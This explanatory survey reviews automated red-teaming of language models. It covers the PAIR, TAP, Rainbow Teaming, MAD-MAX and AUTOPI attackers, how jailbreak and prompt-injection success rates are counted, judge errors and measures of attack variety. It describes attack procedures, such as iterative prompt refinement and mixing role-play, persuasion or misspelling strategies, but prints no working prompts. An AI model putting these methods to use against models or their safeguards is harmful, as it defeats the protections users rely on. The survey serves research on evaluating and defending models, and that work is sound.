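# Automated red teaming of language models with mixed attack strategies, and how fine-tuning changes attack success

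## Jailbreaks, automated attackers and how success is counted

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures and fix them. In automated red teaming, a program carries out the attack. When the target is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that program is usually a second language model, which writes prompts until one makes the target break its safety rules. Developers use the results to compare models, check whether a change has weakened a model's safeguards, and collect examples for further training.

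A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it refuse requests. Developers add refusal later, through safety training. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely, including a refusal when a user asks for help with a violent crime. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) recounts that OpenAI had experts from many fields write prompts by hand to expose GPT-4's failures during its safety training. Carefully worded prompts still got through. A prompt is called a jailbreak if it gets a model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse. The forbidden request is the goal, and a reusable way of presenting it, such as role-play, persuasion or disguised wording, is an attack strategy.

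### From human testers to models testing models

Human red teaming is slow, but it can produce fairly large sets of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released 38,961 attacks and found that models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The other model types in the study showed no such trend.

Earlier that year, a DeepMind team automated the question-writing entirely. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to generate half a million questions, put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and ran a classifier over the replies to find the offensive ones. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. The team then trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive replies, and the rate passed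 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on one pattern that worked. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and it still affects trained attackers.

### PAIR and TAP

Perez and colleagues tried to elicit offensive replies of any kind. Most later attackers have a fixed list of goals and learn from each failure. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and the judge (a model or classifier) decides whether the attack worked. If it didn't, the attacker tries again.

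The first of the two standard versions is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker receives the goal and instructions built around role-play, logical appeal or endorsement by an authority. It writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge returns a verdict. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, response and verdict, writes a short assessment, and then revises the prompt. The attacker has the full history of attempts when it does this, but the target receives only the current prompt.

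PAIR runs 30 such conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, so its query budget (the number of times it may try the target before a goal counts as failed) is 90. It uses many short conversations because Chao and colleagues found that jailbreaks most often came on the first or second query, and that the attacker got stuck repeating itself in very long conversations. Across 100 goals, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B, a weakly protected open model, on 88%, GPT-4 on 48%, Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2 on none. Using only role-play, PAIR still found 82 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

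Mehrotra and colleagues turned this line of attempts into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each prompt it has kept, four in the standard setting.
2. An evaluator model removes the variations that have drifted off the subject and no longer ask for the goal.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
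4. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, up to ten rounds.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a form of beam search, which carries only the best few candidates forward at each depth. With one variation per prompt and no pruning, TAP becomes a single PAIR conversation. The settings allowed up to 400 queries per goal, but the search usually stopped far sooner. TAP jailbroke GPT-4o on 94% of 50 goals with an average of 16.2 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 78% with an average of 40.3.

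Mehrotra and colleagues also removed the two additions one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Full TAP had a success rate of 84% with 22.5 queries. Without branching, the rate fell to 48%, even though the team repeated the search 40 times for each goal to make up for the smaller number of queries. Without the off-subject filter, the rate was 72% and the method needed 55.4 queries. The team's explanation for the filter's effect on success is that only ten prompts are kept after each round, so off-subject prompts can displace relevant ones.

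The targets in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current models. Later work still builds on the search procedures. For example, *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) keeps TAP's tree and feeds it combinations of strategies from a library.

### Access to the target, and fine-tuning

PAIR and TAP need only the ability to send prompts and read answers. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, sort attacks by what the attacker can reach:

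- White-box access covers everything inside the target, including its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output.
- Black-box access covers queries and answers only.
- No-box access gives no feedback from the target at all. The attacker must prepare a prompt elsewhere, perhaps on another model, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

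The best-known white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to build a string of characters that it appends to the request. The string is often meaningless to humans. In tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal.

Whatever access the attacker has, fine-tuning can change the target model. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A company takes the released weights, supplies example requests with the answers it wants, and adjusts the weights to make each word of those answers more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might train a table B of 4,096 rows by 8 columns and a table A of 8 rows by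 4,096 columns, then use W + BA in place of W. It would then train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. The 8 is the "rank", which the user chooses.

Ordinary fine-tuning adapts a model to a task or field, such as customer service, and isn't intended to change its safety. Safety fine-tuning aims to make a model refuse or resist attacks. Models learn to refuse through training, so either kind of fine-tuning may change that behavior, and a test of the original model doesn't show how safe the fine-tuned one is.

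### Success per attempt and success per goal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. These are different quantities, and papers use the same name for both. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, who train an attacker by reinforcement learning, divide the number of successful attack samples by the number of samples. PAIR and TAP count goals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the goal-level rate in a form equivalent to this:

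ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

Here n is the number of goals, qᵢ is one goal, yᵢₜ is the target's answer on try t, J is the judge's verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure) and K is the query budget. The term in square brackets adds 1 for a goal if any of its K tries succeeds, so success on the first try counts the same as success on the ninetieth. *RedDarwin* (2026) distinguishes the two quantities by giving goal-level success its own symbol, ASR@b, where b is the budget.

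A larger budget of tries can greatly raise the success rate on its own. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that succeeds on 10% of tries fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so with ten tries per goal it succeeds on about 65% of goals. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries succeeds on about 60% of goals if it has 90 tries at each.

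The formula needs care because real goals are not equally hard. Suppose attacks always succeed on one goal in ten and never on the other nine. The success rate per attempt is again 10%, but ten attempts at each goal still succeed on only 10% of goals. The result for a larger budget depends on how many goals have some chance of success, so the average per attempt does not determine it.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests, varying settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Many requests had become slightly less likely to succeed, but more had gone from almost no chance of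 success to a small one, and 49 tries were enough to turn small chances into successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues reexamine a published comparison in which a method that varies sampling settings scored 89% on Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. The first figure counted the best of 392 answers per request, and the second counted a single answer. A 1% chance of success per independent try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence that the first method is better. They suggest a baseline of sending the plain request many times. On Llama 2 7B, 50 answers per request at a high temperature produced at least one success for 83% of 160 requests. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, though with a different judge.

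Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the attack budget can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a fictional-scenario attack when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When both could draw at most five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole difference. Readers can't determine which attack is stronger from a table that omits these settings.

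### Judge error

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with three judges. The simplest, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Another, the language model Qwen3, followed a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the answer is. For attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with Qwen3.

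Much of the gap comes from answers that neither refuse nor help. In 31 of 50 cases on Vicuna, the model only translated the request back into English. However, Qwen3 was more lenient than the third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, on the fictional-scenario attack, giving it a success rate of 37.3% where the classifier gave it 0%. Newer judges disagree too. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave the same models.

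Would it help to use one judge throughout? Only if its errors fall evenly. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models against which attacks truly succeed half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of successful attacks on the second model and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer, although the true rates are the same.

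Chao and colleagues measured such errors for the PAIR paper by comparing six candidate judges with human labels on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 88% of the time but counted 16% of failed jailbreaks as successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, made that mistake on only 7% of failures but missed 47% of real jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount. For the TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues chose GPT-4 and measured 13% false positives and no misses against human labels. PAIR's success rates therefore come from a judge that tends to undercount in its own paper and one that tends to overcount in the TAP paper.

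Some recent judges do better, at least on the answers their developers checked. The judge in *RedDarwin* agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 answers. The panel of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) did worse. It passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the panels tested. Human annotators also find encoded, transformed or narrative answers difficult to judge. The benchmark therefore grades models against a fixed reference and does not treat the raw rates as precise.

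*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) is the most direct comparison of judges. It tests six widely used judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, with the same underlying language model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits the forbidden request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. On the first set, of 400 answers, it was 92.3% accurate and counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. On the second, of 330 answers with all refusals removed, it was 95.2% accurate and counted 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes. Both sets are in English. The team behind JADES built the first set, which could have favored JADES, but its lead on the second is evidence against that explanation.

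Accuracy makes the weaker judges look better than they are, because only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set were real jailbreaks. A judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, scored 85.5%. Mu's figures imply that it labelled 85 answers as jailbreaks, of which 55 were real, and missed 18 others. Its estimate of the overall success rate is off by less than four percentage points because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But more than a third of the jailbreaks it reports are false, which is a problem for anyone who wants to collect working attacks and not just count them.

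More tries per goal also make false positives more likely. If a judge marks 5.8% of failed attacks as successes, as JADES did on the first set, and its errors are independent, ten tries per goal would produce an ASR of about 45% even if every attack failed. This inflated ASR should be lower in practice where most answers are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for scoring single answers may produce too many false positives when the best of 90 answers counts.

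Even with the same budget and a perfect judge, success rates can differ because of the attacker model or the exact version of the target. Schoepf and colleagues ran TAP on GPT-4o with the same 50 goals and tree settings as Mehrotra and colleagues, and got a 44% success rate, compared with 94% in the original paper. They used a later version of GPT-4o as the target, and GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge and Vicuna as the attacker. The attacker may well matter, because when Chao and colleagues swapped attackers in PAIR, the safety-trained GPT-3.5 did worse than two open models, one of them far smaller. But since all three changed at once, the two results are not enough to determine how much each change contributed to the 50-point gap.

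## How the variety of a set of attacks is measured

An attack success rate measures how often attacks work, but not how varied they are. Suppose role-play prompts break a model on 50 of 100 goals, and persuasion prompts also break it on 50. An attacker who uses both strategies succeeds on only 50 goals if the two sets are the same, but on all 100 if they don't overlap.

The difference matters to developers because an attacker needs only one strategy that works. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. An attacker with a free choice of techniques should do at least as well as a restricted one, so the 60% overstated how robust the model was.

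Developers also train models on the attacks that red teaming finds. If those attacks are too similar, a model may learn to resist only attacks like them. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training data. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Word overlap, distance, the Vendi score and coverage

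The simplest measures compare wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a sentence's word sequences also appear in a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU uses the other prompts in the set as the references. For k prompts x₁ to xₖ,

Self-BLEU = (1/k) × Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all prompts except xᵢ)

BLEU(x, R) = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the n-word sequences in x that also occur in the references R, and b is a penalty for prompts shorter than the references. A Self-BLEU near 1 means the prompts are nearly copies of each other, and lower values mean more variety. Self-BLEU is good at detecting reused templates. It is less reliable at detecting a reused strategy, because a role-play prompt reworded from start to finish shares few word sequences with the original.

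Embedding measures try to get past the wording. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and cosine similarity scores how closely two such lists point the same way. The mean pairwise distance is

d = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced for machine learning in general, turns the same similarities into an effective number of different items. It starts from a table K that holds the similarity of every prompt to every other. Dividing K by k and taking its eigenvalues λᵢ gives a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The score is

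VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score for k prompts is 1 if they are all identical and k if they are completely unrelated. Four prompts that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, give eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and therefore a score of 2. The user chooses the similarity function, which determines the kind of variety the score measures.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score that give rare items more or less weight. For order q, the score is (Σᵢ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), and the original is the limit as q approaches 1. If a set has ten prompts, of which seven are identical and three are unrelated to any other, the score is 3.2 at order 0.5, 2.6 at order 1 and 1.4 at infinite order. Low orders are therefore useful for checking whether a set contains anything unusual, and high orders for checking whether duplicates dominate it.

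Coverage works differently, because someone has to list the categories in advance. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a grid of 14 risk categories, such as violent crimes or privacy, by 11 attack strategies, such as role-play or slang. They define

Coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-Score = Σ (harm score of the best prompt in each filled cell)

The harm score runs from 0 to 1, so the highest possible QD-Score on this grid is 154.

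These measures can disagree even on a tiny set of prompts. Compare four prompts that apply one strategy to four unrelated goals with four prompts that apply four strategies to one goal. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, supply realistic similarities for both cases. They had a language model write prompts for 50 goals using strategies from two published lists, and then compared the embeddings. With one list and one embedding model, prompts with the same strategy but different goals had an average similarity of 0.347. Prompts with the same goal but different strategies had an average of 0.649. If every pair in the example has the average similarity, and the four goals belong to different risk categories, the results are:

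| Measure | One strategy, four goals | Four strategies, one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Vendi score | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Distinct strategies | 1 | 4 |
| Grid cells filled | 4 | 4 |

The set with a single strategy scores as more varied on both embedding measures. The two sets fill the same number of cells in the grid of strategies and risk categories, because an attack in a new risk category fills a new cell just as an attack with a new strategy does. Grid coverage is therefore ambiguous unless the results also show how many strategies and how many risk categories the filled cells include.

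### Searching for attacks with a grid

A grid can guide the search for attacks as well as measure their variety. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution found so far for each cell of a grid. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell's risk category and strategy, and the model under attack answers the new prompt. A judge then compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program stores the more successful prompt in the cell. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), starting from stored prompts helps because one that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for hacking.

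*Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges limits to its method. The categories are fixed before the search begins, so the search can't add a cell for an unlisted strategy. The size of the grid also caps the number of prompts, although a single run can produce hundreds. Because the search isn't directed at a particular goal, it is less likely than PAIR to produce a prompt for one specific request.

Wang and colleagues use a similar grid to train attackers. Earlier trained attackers had often earned rewards for prompts whose wording or embeddings differed from previous ones. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts can be far apart by such measures without being different kinds of attack. Their system instead asks an attacker for a particular risk category c and strategy s, and gives it the reward

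P(the answer falls in category c) × P(the prompt uses strategy s) × harm score

where judge models supply all three numbers. Four attackers share the strategies between them, and every so often the system reassigns each strategy to an attacker that already tends to produce it.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, these attackers filled 96% of the cells, with a QD-Score of 102.2. An attacker whose training kept prompts apart by edit distance and embedding distance filled 74% and scored 80.2, one trained only for success filled 58% and scored 64.2, and Rainbow Teaming filled 40% and scored 32.1. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score of about 0.7 for all three trained systems, so the new method's advantage over the other two comes from filling more cells rather than from stronger attacks within them.

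This supports the argument that distance is a poor substitute for strategy, but the comparison favors the new method because only its attackers were rewarded for filling the grid. A cell also counts as filled whether or not its prompt succeeds. Wang and colleagues checked for one source of bias by having a judge model that wasn't used in training relabel the strategies. The QD-Score fell only to 96.2, against 71.7 for the runner-up, so the attackers probably hadn't just learned the quirks of one judge. However, the new judge used the same 11 strategies, so the check doesn't test whether the lead would hold with a different list.

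### Separating strategies from goals

Embedding distance can mislead because it can make an attacker look varied simply because its goals are varied. In Song and colleagues' similarity experiment, changing the strategy lowered the similarity of two prompts by 0.07 to 0.13 across both lists of strategies and both embedding models, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

They deal with this by varying two choices in the distance measure. The first is whether to compare only prompts for the same goal ("within") or all prompts in the benchmark ("across"). With ten prompts for each of ten goals, pooling gives 4,950 pairs, of which only 450 share a goal, so about nine in ten comparisons include a difference in subject. The second is whether to erase the goal using LEACE, which changes the embeddings so that no linear classifier can tell which goal a prompt was written for. Distances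 between the altered embeddings mostly reflect strategy and framing.

Erasing the goal greatly changes the rankings. On 520 goals from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, the attacker ADV-LLM had an "across" distance of 0.305 before erasure and 0.004 afterwards, so nearly all of its apparent variety had come from the goals. Jailbreak-R1, which was trained to produce varied prompts, fell from second to eighth among ten attackers. CoFiBreak, the team's own attacker, rose from a tie for fifth to first.

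CoFiBreak's rise is weaker evidence than the other two changes, because its training rewarded distance between goal-erased embeddings. The ranking also depends on which pairs are compared, since a rival, TROJail, is slightly ahead when only pairs that share a goal are counted. LEACE removes only the information about the goal that a linear classifier could use, so some may remain.

Song and colleagues therefore also count named strategies, from a list of 397 that was not used in training. The training reward used seven broad categories instead. In replays on three models that CoFiBreak had not trained against, its successes contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as an equal number of successes from SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. This count is better evidence of variety than the distances because it doesn't depend on the measure that training rewarded.

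### Sample size, surface edits and shared taxonomies

Song and colleagues compare equal numbers of successes because a larger set of attacks will usually contain more strategies. The technique, called rarefaction, comes from ecology, where a longer survey finds more species. If an attacker has N successes, and strategy s appears in nₛ of them, a random sample of k successes contains on average

Σₛ [1 − C(N − nₛ, k) / C(N, k)]

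different strategies, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The term in square brackets is the chance that strategy s appears in the sample at least once. A strategy found in 2 of 400 successes has only a 43% chance of appearing in a sample of 98, so small samples hide rare strategies.

*AUTOPI* is a useful test case for this problem and for another, measuring coverage with the same taxonomy that was used to generate the attacks. It concerns prompt injection, in which text in an email or web page makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack for each of 132 sub-techniques in PIATLAS, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis also devised, and then reworks the attacks that fail. PIATLAS groups the sub-techniques into 34 techniques, and a technique counts as covered if at least one successful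 attack uses it.

AUTOPI does much better by that measure than by success rate. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with equal compute, it succeeded in 42.9% of the scenarios against the model Qwen3.6-35B, while Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1%. But AUTOPI's successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for Climbing the Hill and 22 for PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim to authority.

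An attacker that works through a checklist is likely to score well on it, so Damianakis and Psounis ran several checks for circularity. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each attack from its text alone, and a label needed at least two votes. Of the labeled successes from the taxonomy sweep, 73% carried the sub-technique that the language model had been asked for, so the labels usually match the instructions but don't just repeat them.

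AUTOPI's lead was smaller when the methods were compared on equal numbers of successful attacks. In samples of 98 successes, its attacks covered an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. In samples of eight, PIMiner led AUTOPI by 14.3 to 10.1, and AUTOPI led only in samples of about 60 or more. PIMiner does well in small samples because each of its attacks combines several techniques and is labelled with all of them, so a few prompts can cover much of the list of techniques.

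Another measure has the opposite bias. The Jaccard distance between two attacks with technique sets A and B is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 0 if they use the same techniques and 1 if they share none. The average was 0.75 for AUTOPI, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. But small sets are less likely to overlap, so attacks with few techniques have an advantage. For attackers that mix strategies, it helps to know the number of strategies per prompt alongside either measure. Neither one shows how many different combinations an attacker has tried. Counting those is hard, since 132 sub-techniques make 8,646 possible pairs.

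The last check used embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis replaced the goal, names and addresses in each attack with placeholders, and calculated mean distances and Vendi scores with two embedding models. The first model was instructed to represent rhetorical strategy, not topic, and with it AUTOPI and PIMiner both had a Vendi score of 9.7. With the second model, PIMiner scored higher, at 13.9, while AUTOPI scored between 10.6 and 11.8.

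AUTOPI ranked first for variety with both embedding models only when the comparison excluded scenarios that a standard attack from the benchmark already breaks. AUTOPI tries that attack first in every scenario, so its successes in the excluded ones are copies of one template. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what the search adds, but not for describing everything the attacker produces. There is good evidence that AUTOPI covers more of its own taxonomy, at least for larger samples, but mixed evidence that its attacks are more varied in general.

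Coverage is harder to inflate with surface edits than distance is. Damianakis and Psounis point to earlier work in which attackers increased their measured distance by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant openings. These edits don't change the technique, so they don't increase coverage. Another remedy is to remove near-copies before measuring. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) discards a successful prompt if too many of its two-word sequences match those of an earlier one. This catches small changes but not thorough rewording.

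### Success after the target has a defense

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, test whether a defense against one set of attacks stops the next, rather than comparing the prompts themselves. They search for strategies that work on the target, defend the target against those strategies, and then attack it again. If an attacker has only variations on one idea, the defense should stop most of the second round. Liu and colleagues call the second-round success rate "defense generalization diversity".

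The results can differ sharply from those of embedding measures. Averaged over 16 models, a fixed collection of human-written jailbreak templates looked the most varied, with a mean similarity of 0.36 between strategies, but its success rate fell from 37.4% to 13.2% after the defense. The strategies from AUTO-RT, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, were more alike, with a mean similarity of 0.52, yet its success rate hardly changed, from 38.4% to 38.2%. On Llama 2 13B, a simpler reinforcement-learning attacker had slightly more varied strategies than AUTO-RT by similarity, but its second-round success rate was 1.2%, compared with 10.9% for AUTO-RT.

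This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it shows whether fixing the known problems leaves others open. But it mixes variety with the ability to find new attacks, which a fixed collection of templates doesn't have. The result also depends on the defense. Against R2D2, a model already trained to resist attacks, AUTO-RT's success rate rose from 12.5% in the first round to 41.8% in the second. Variety alone can't explain why the model became easier to attack after a defense. The second search may have found better attacks by chance, or the defense may have weakened the model in some other way.

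### What variety costs

A search for varied attacks uses some of its attempts on strategies or subjects that work less often. Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off on Llama 3.1 8B, using written policies for 14 risk categories instead of a list of specific goals. For each policy, the attacker wrote 20,000 prompts, and a prompt counted as successful only if all five answers sampled from the target were unsafe. A policy counted as covered if more than 10% of its prompts succeeded. To measure variety, they clustered the embeddings of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy and counted each cluster as a topic.

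| Attacker | Policies covered | Average success rate | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Untrained, told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on successful prompts with near-duplicates removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

Ordinary training more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates by starting with a larger pool of successful prompts and repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar, until the training set was the same size as before. This lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points and the number of policies covered by one, but raised the number of topics by 90%. On these figures, most of the narrowing from training can be avoided with little loss in success rate or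 policy coverage.

"Coverage" has a different meaning here than in *AUTOPI*. A single strong strategy can push many policies past the 10% threshold, so coverage of policies can rise while the variety of strategies falls. The topic counts don't reliably measure the variety of strategies either, because they come from embeddings that still contain the goal. They also depend on how close two prompts must be to share a cluster, although the attacker trained without near-duplicates found more topics at every setting Hu and colleagues tried.

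Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when the target learns from the attacks. After the target had two rounds of safety training, the untrained attacker's success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7%, and its number of topics from 196 to 165. For an attacker trained on data that favored both variety and natural wording, the success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics from 321 to 306. The trained attacker kept a larger share of its success, but it was also trained again against the updated target before each round, so the result doesn't show how much variety helped.

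## Benchmark tests of attackers that mix strategies from a library

PAIR and TAP rely on the attacker model to generate new approaches, but it often repeats the same one. Schoepf and colleagues found that, for one goal, all four of TAP's starting branches opened with the same three words. Several newer attackers instead start from a library of known strategies, and some combine two or more strategies in a single prompt. These attackers have high success rates in benchmark tests, but it is harder to establish that mixing strategies causes those rates.

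### How MAD-MAX works

MAD-MAX (Modular And Diverse Malicious Attack MiXtures) keeps TAP's search tree and adds a strategy library, a filter for near-identical prompts and a way to merge attempts from different branches. Schoepf and colleagues filled the library with 129 templates, 87 from PyRIT (Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit) and 42 from earlier research on persuasion. A language model sorts the templates into 11 clusters, ten matching Rainbow Teaming's strategy categories and one covering persuasion. When a user adds a new strategy to the library, the model assigns it to a cluster.

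For each goal, the search then runs as follows:

1. A selecting model reads short descriptions of the 11 clusters and picks the three that seem most likely to work.
2. It reads the strategies in those three clusters and picks four pairs, one for each branch of the tree.
3. The attacker writes a prompt for each branch that combines the two strategies.
4. If two prompts have a cosine similarity above 0.95, the filter removes the duplicate.
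5. TAP's usual off-subject check, queries to the target and scoring follow.
6. If no answer scores 10, the search merges the records of the best attempts from different branches and gives them to the attacker for the next round, up to ten rounds.

Choosing clusters first means the selecting model doesn't have to read all 129 templates for every goal. The filter saves model calls, because each prompt that passes it requires three: one to check the prompt's subject, one to get the target's answer and one to score that answer.

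If the goal is a fabricated news story about a political candidate, the selecting model might choose the clusters for role-play, misspellings and persuasion. Branch A could combine role-play with an appeal to authority, branch B could combine role-play with misspellings, and branches C and D could use two other pairs. If the prompts from C and D turn out almost identical, the filter removes D. The target answers the other three, and the judge scores the answers 2, 7 and 4. None of these counts as a jailbreak, so the search merges records across branches, for example A's with B's. In the next round, the attacker can see how the target responded to both approaches and write a prompt that draws on each.

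### The test against TAP

Schoepf and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 goals, using the tree settings that TAP's developers recommend. GPT-4o was the attacker and the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo selected the clusters and strategies, because GPT-4o refused to answer when given so many attack examples at once.

| Target | Attacker | ASR | Average queries | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TAP | 44% | 30.8 | 3.8 |
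| GPT-4o | MAD-MAX | 96% | 12.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | TAP | 88% | 15.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | MAD-MAX | 98% | 8.8 | 1.9 |

MAD-MAX jailbroke GPT-4o on 26 more goals than TAP did, far more than chance would explain. On Gemini-Pro it succeeded on only five more, a gap that can't reliably be distinguished from chance in one run on 50 goals. MAD-MAX's only failure on Gemini-Pro occurred because GPT-4o, the attacker model, refused to write prompts for a goal about child sexual abuse material. With GPT-4o as the target, MAD-MAX also failed on a goal about acquiring firearms illegally. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has a specific safeguard for that subject.

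The query averages probably leave out failed goals. TAP failed on 56% of goals with GPT-4o as the target. If those searches had all run for ten rounds and been counted, TAP's average would have been at least six rounds rather than 3.8. Its average of 30.8 queries therefore seems to cover only the 22 goals where it succeeded, presumably the easier ones, while MAD-MAX's average of 12.9 seems to cover 48. On the same goals, the gap in queries between TAP and MAD-MAX could well be larger than these averages suggest.

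MAD-MAX's prompts were also less alike than TAP's, both within each round and from one round to the next. Schoepf and colleagues compared prompts for the same goal, so a varied list of goals couldn't inflate the result. But they measured similarity over all attempts, not just successful ones, and did not count distinct strategies. Similarity to the previous round rose around rounds six and seven, which they interpret as MAD-MAX refining prompts that had nearly worked. However, the later rounds contain few goals, and only one was still unbroken by the end of round seven.

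### What the MAD-MAX test leaves open

TAP is the only competing method in the test, and its 44% success rate on GPT-4o is far below the 94% in its own paper. The switch from Vicuna to GPT-4o as the attacker may be part of the reason. If so, a library could help by supplying strategies that GPT-4o would not have produced on its own, even if the prompts did not combine them.

TAP's prompts also mixed strategies to some extent. Apart from the added strategies, both methods give the attacker the same instructions, which already recommend disguising sensitive words and using role-play. The test therefore compares one general set of strategies with pairs chosen for each goal, rather than single strategies with mixtures.

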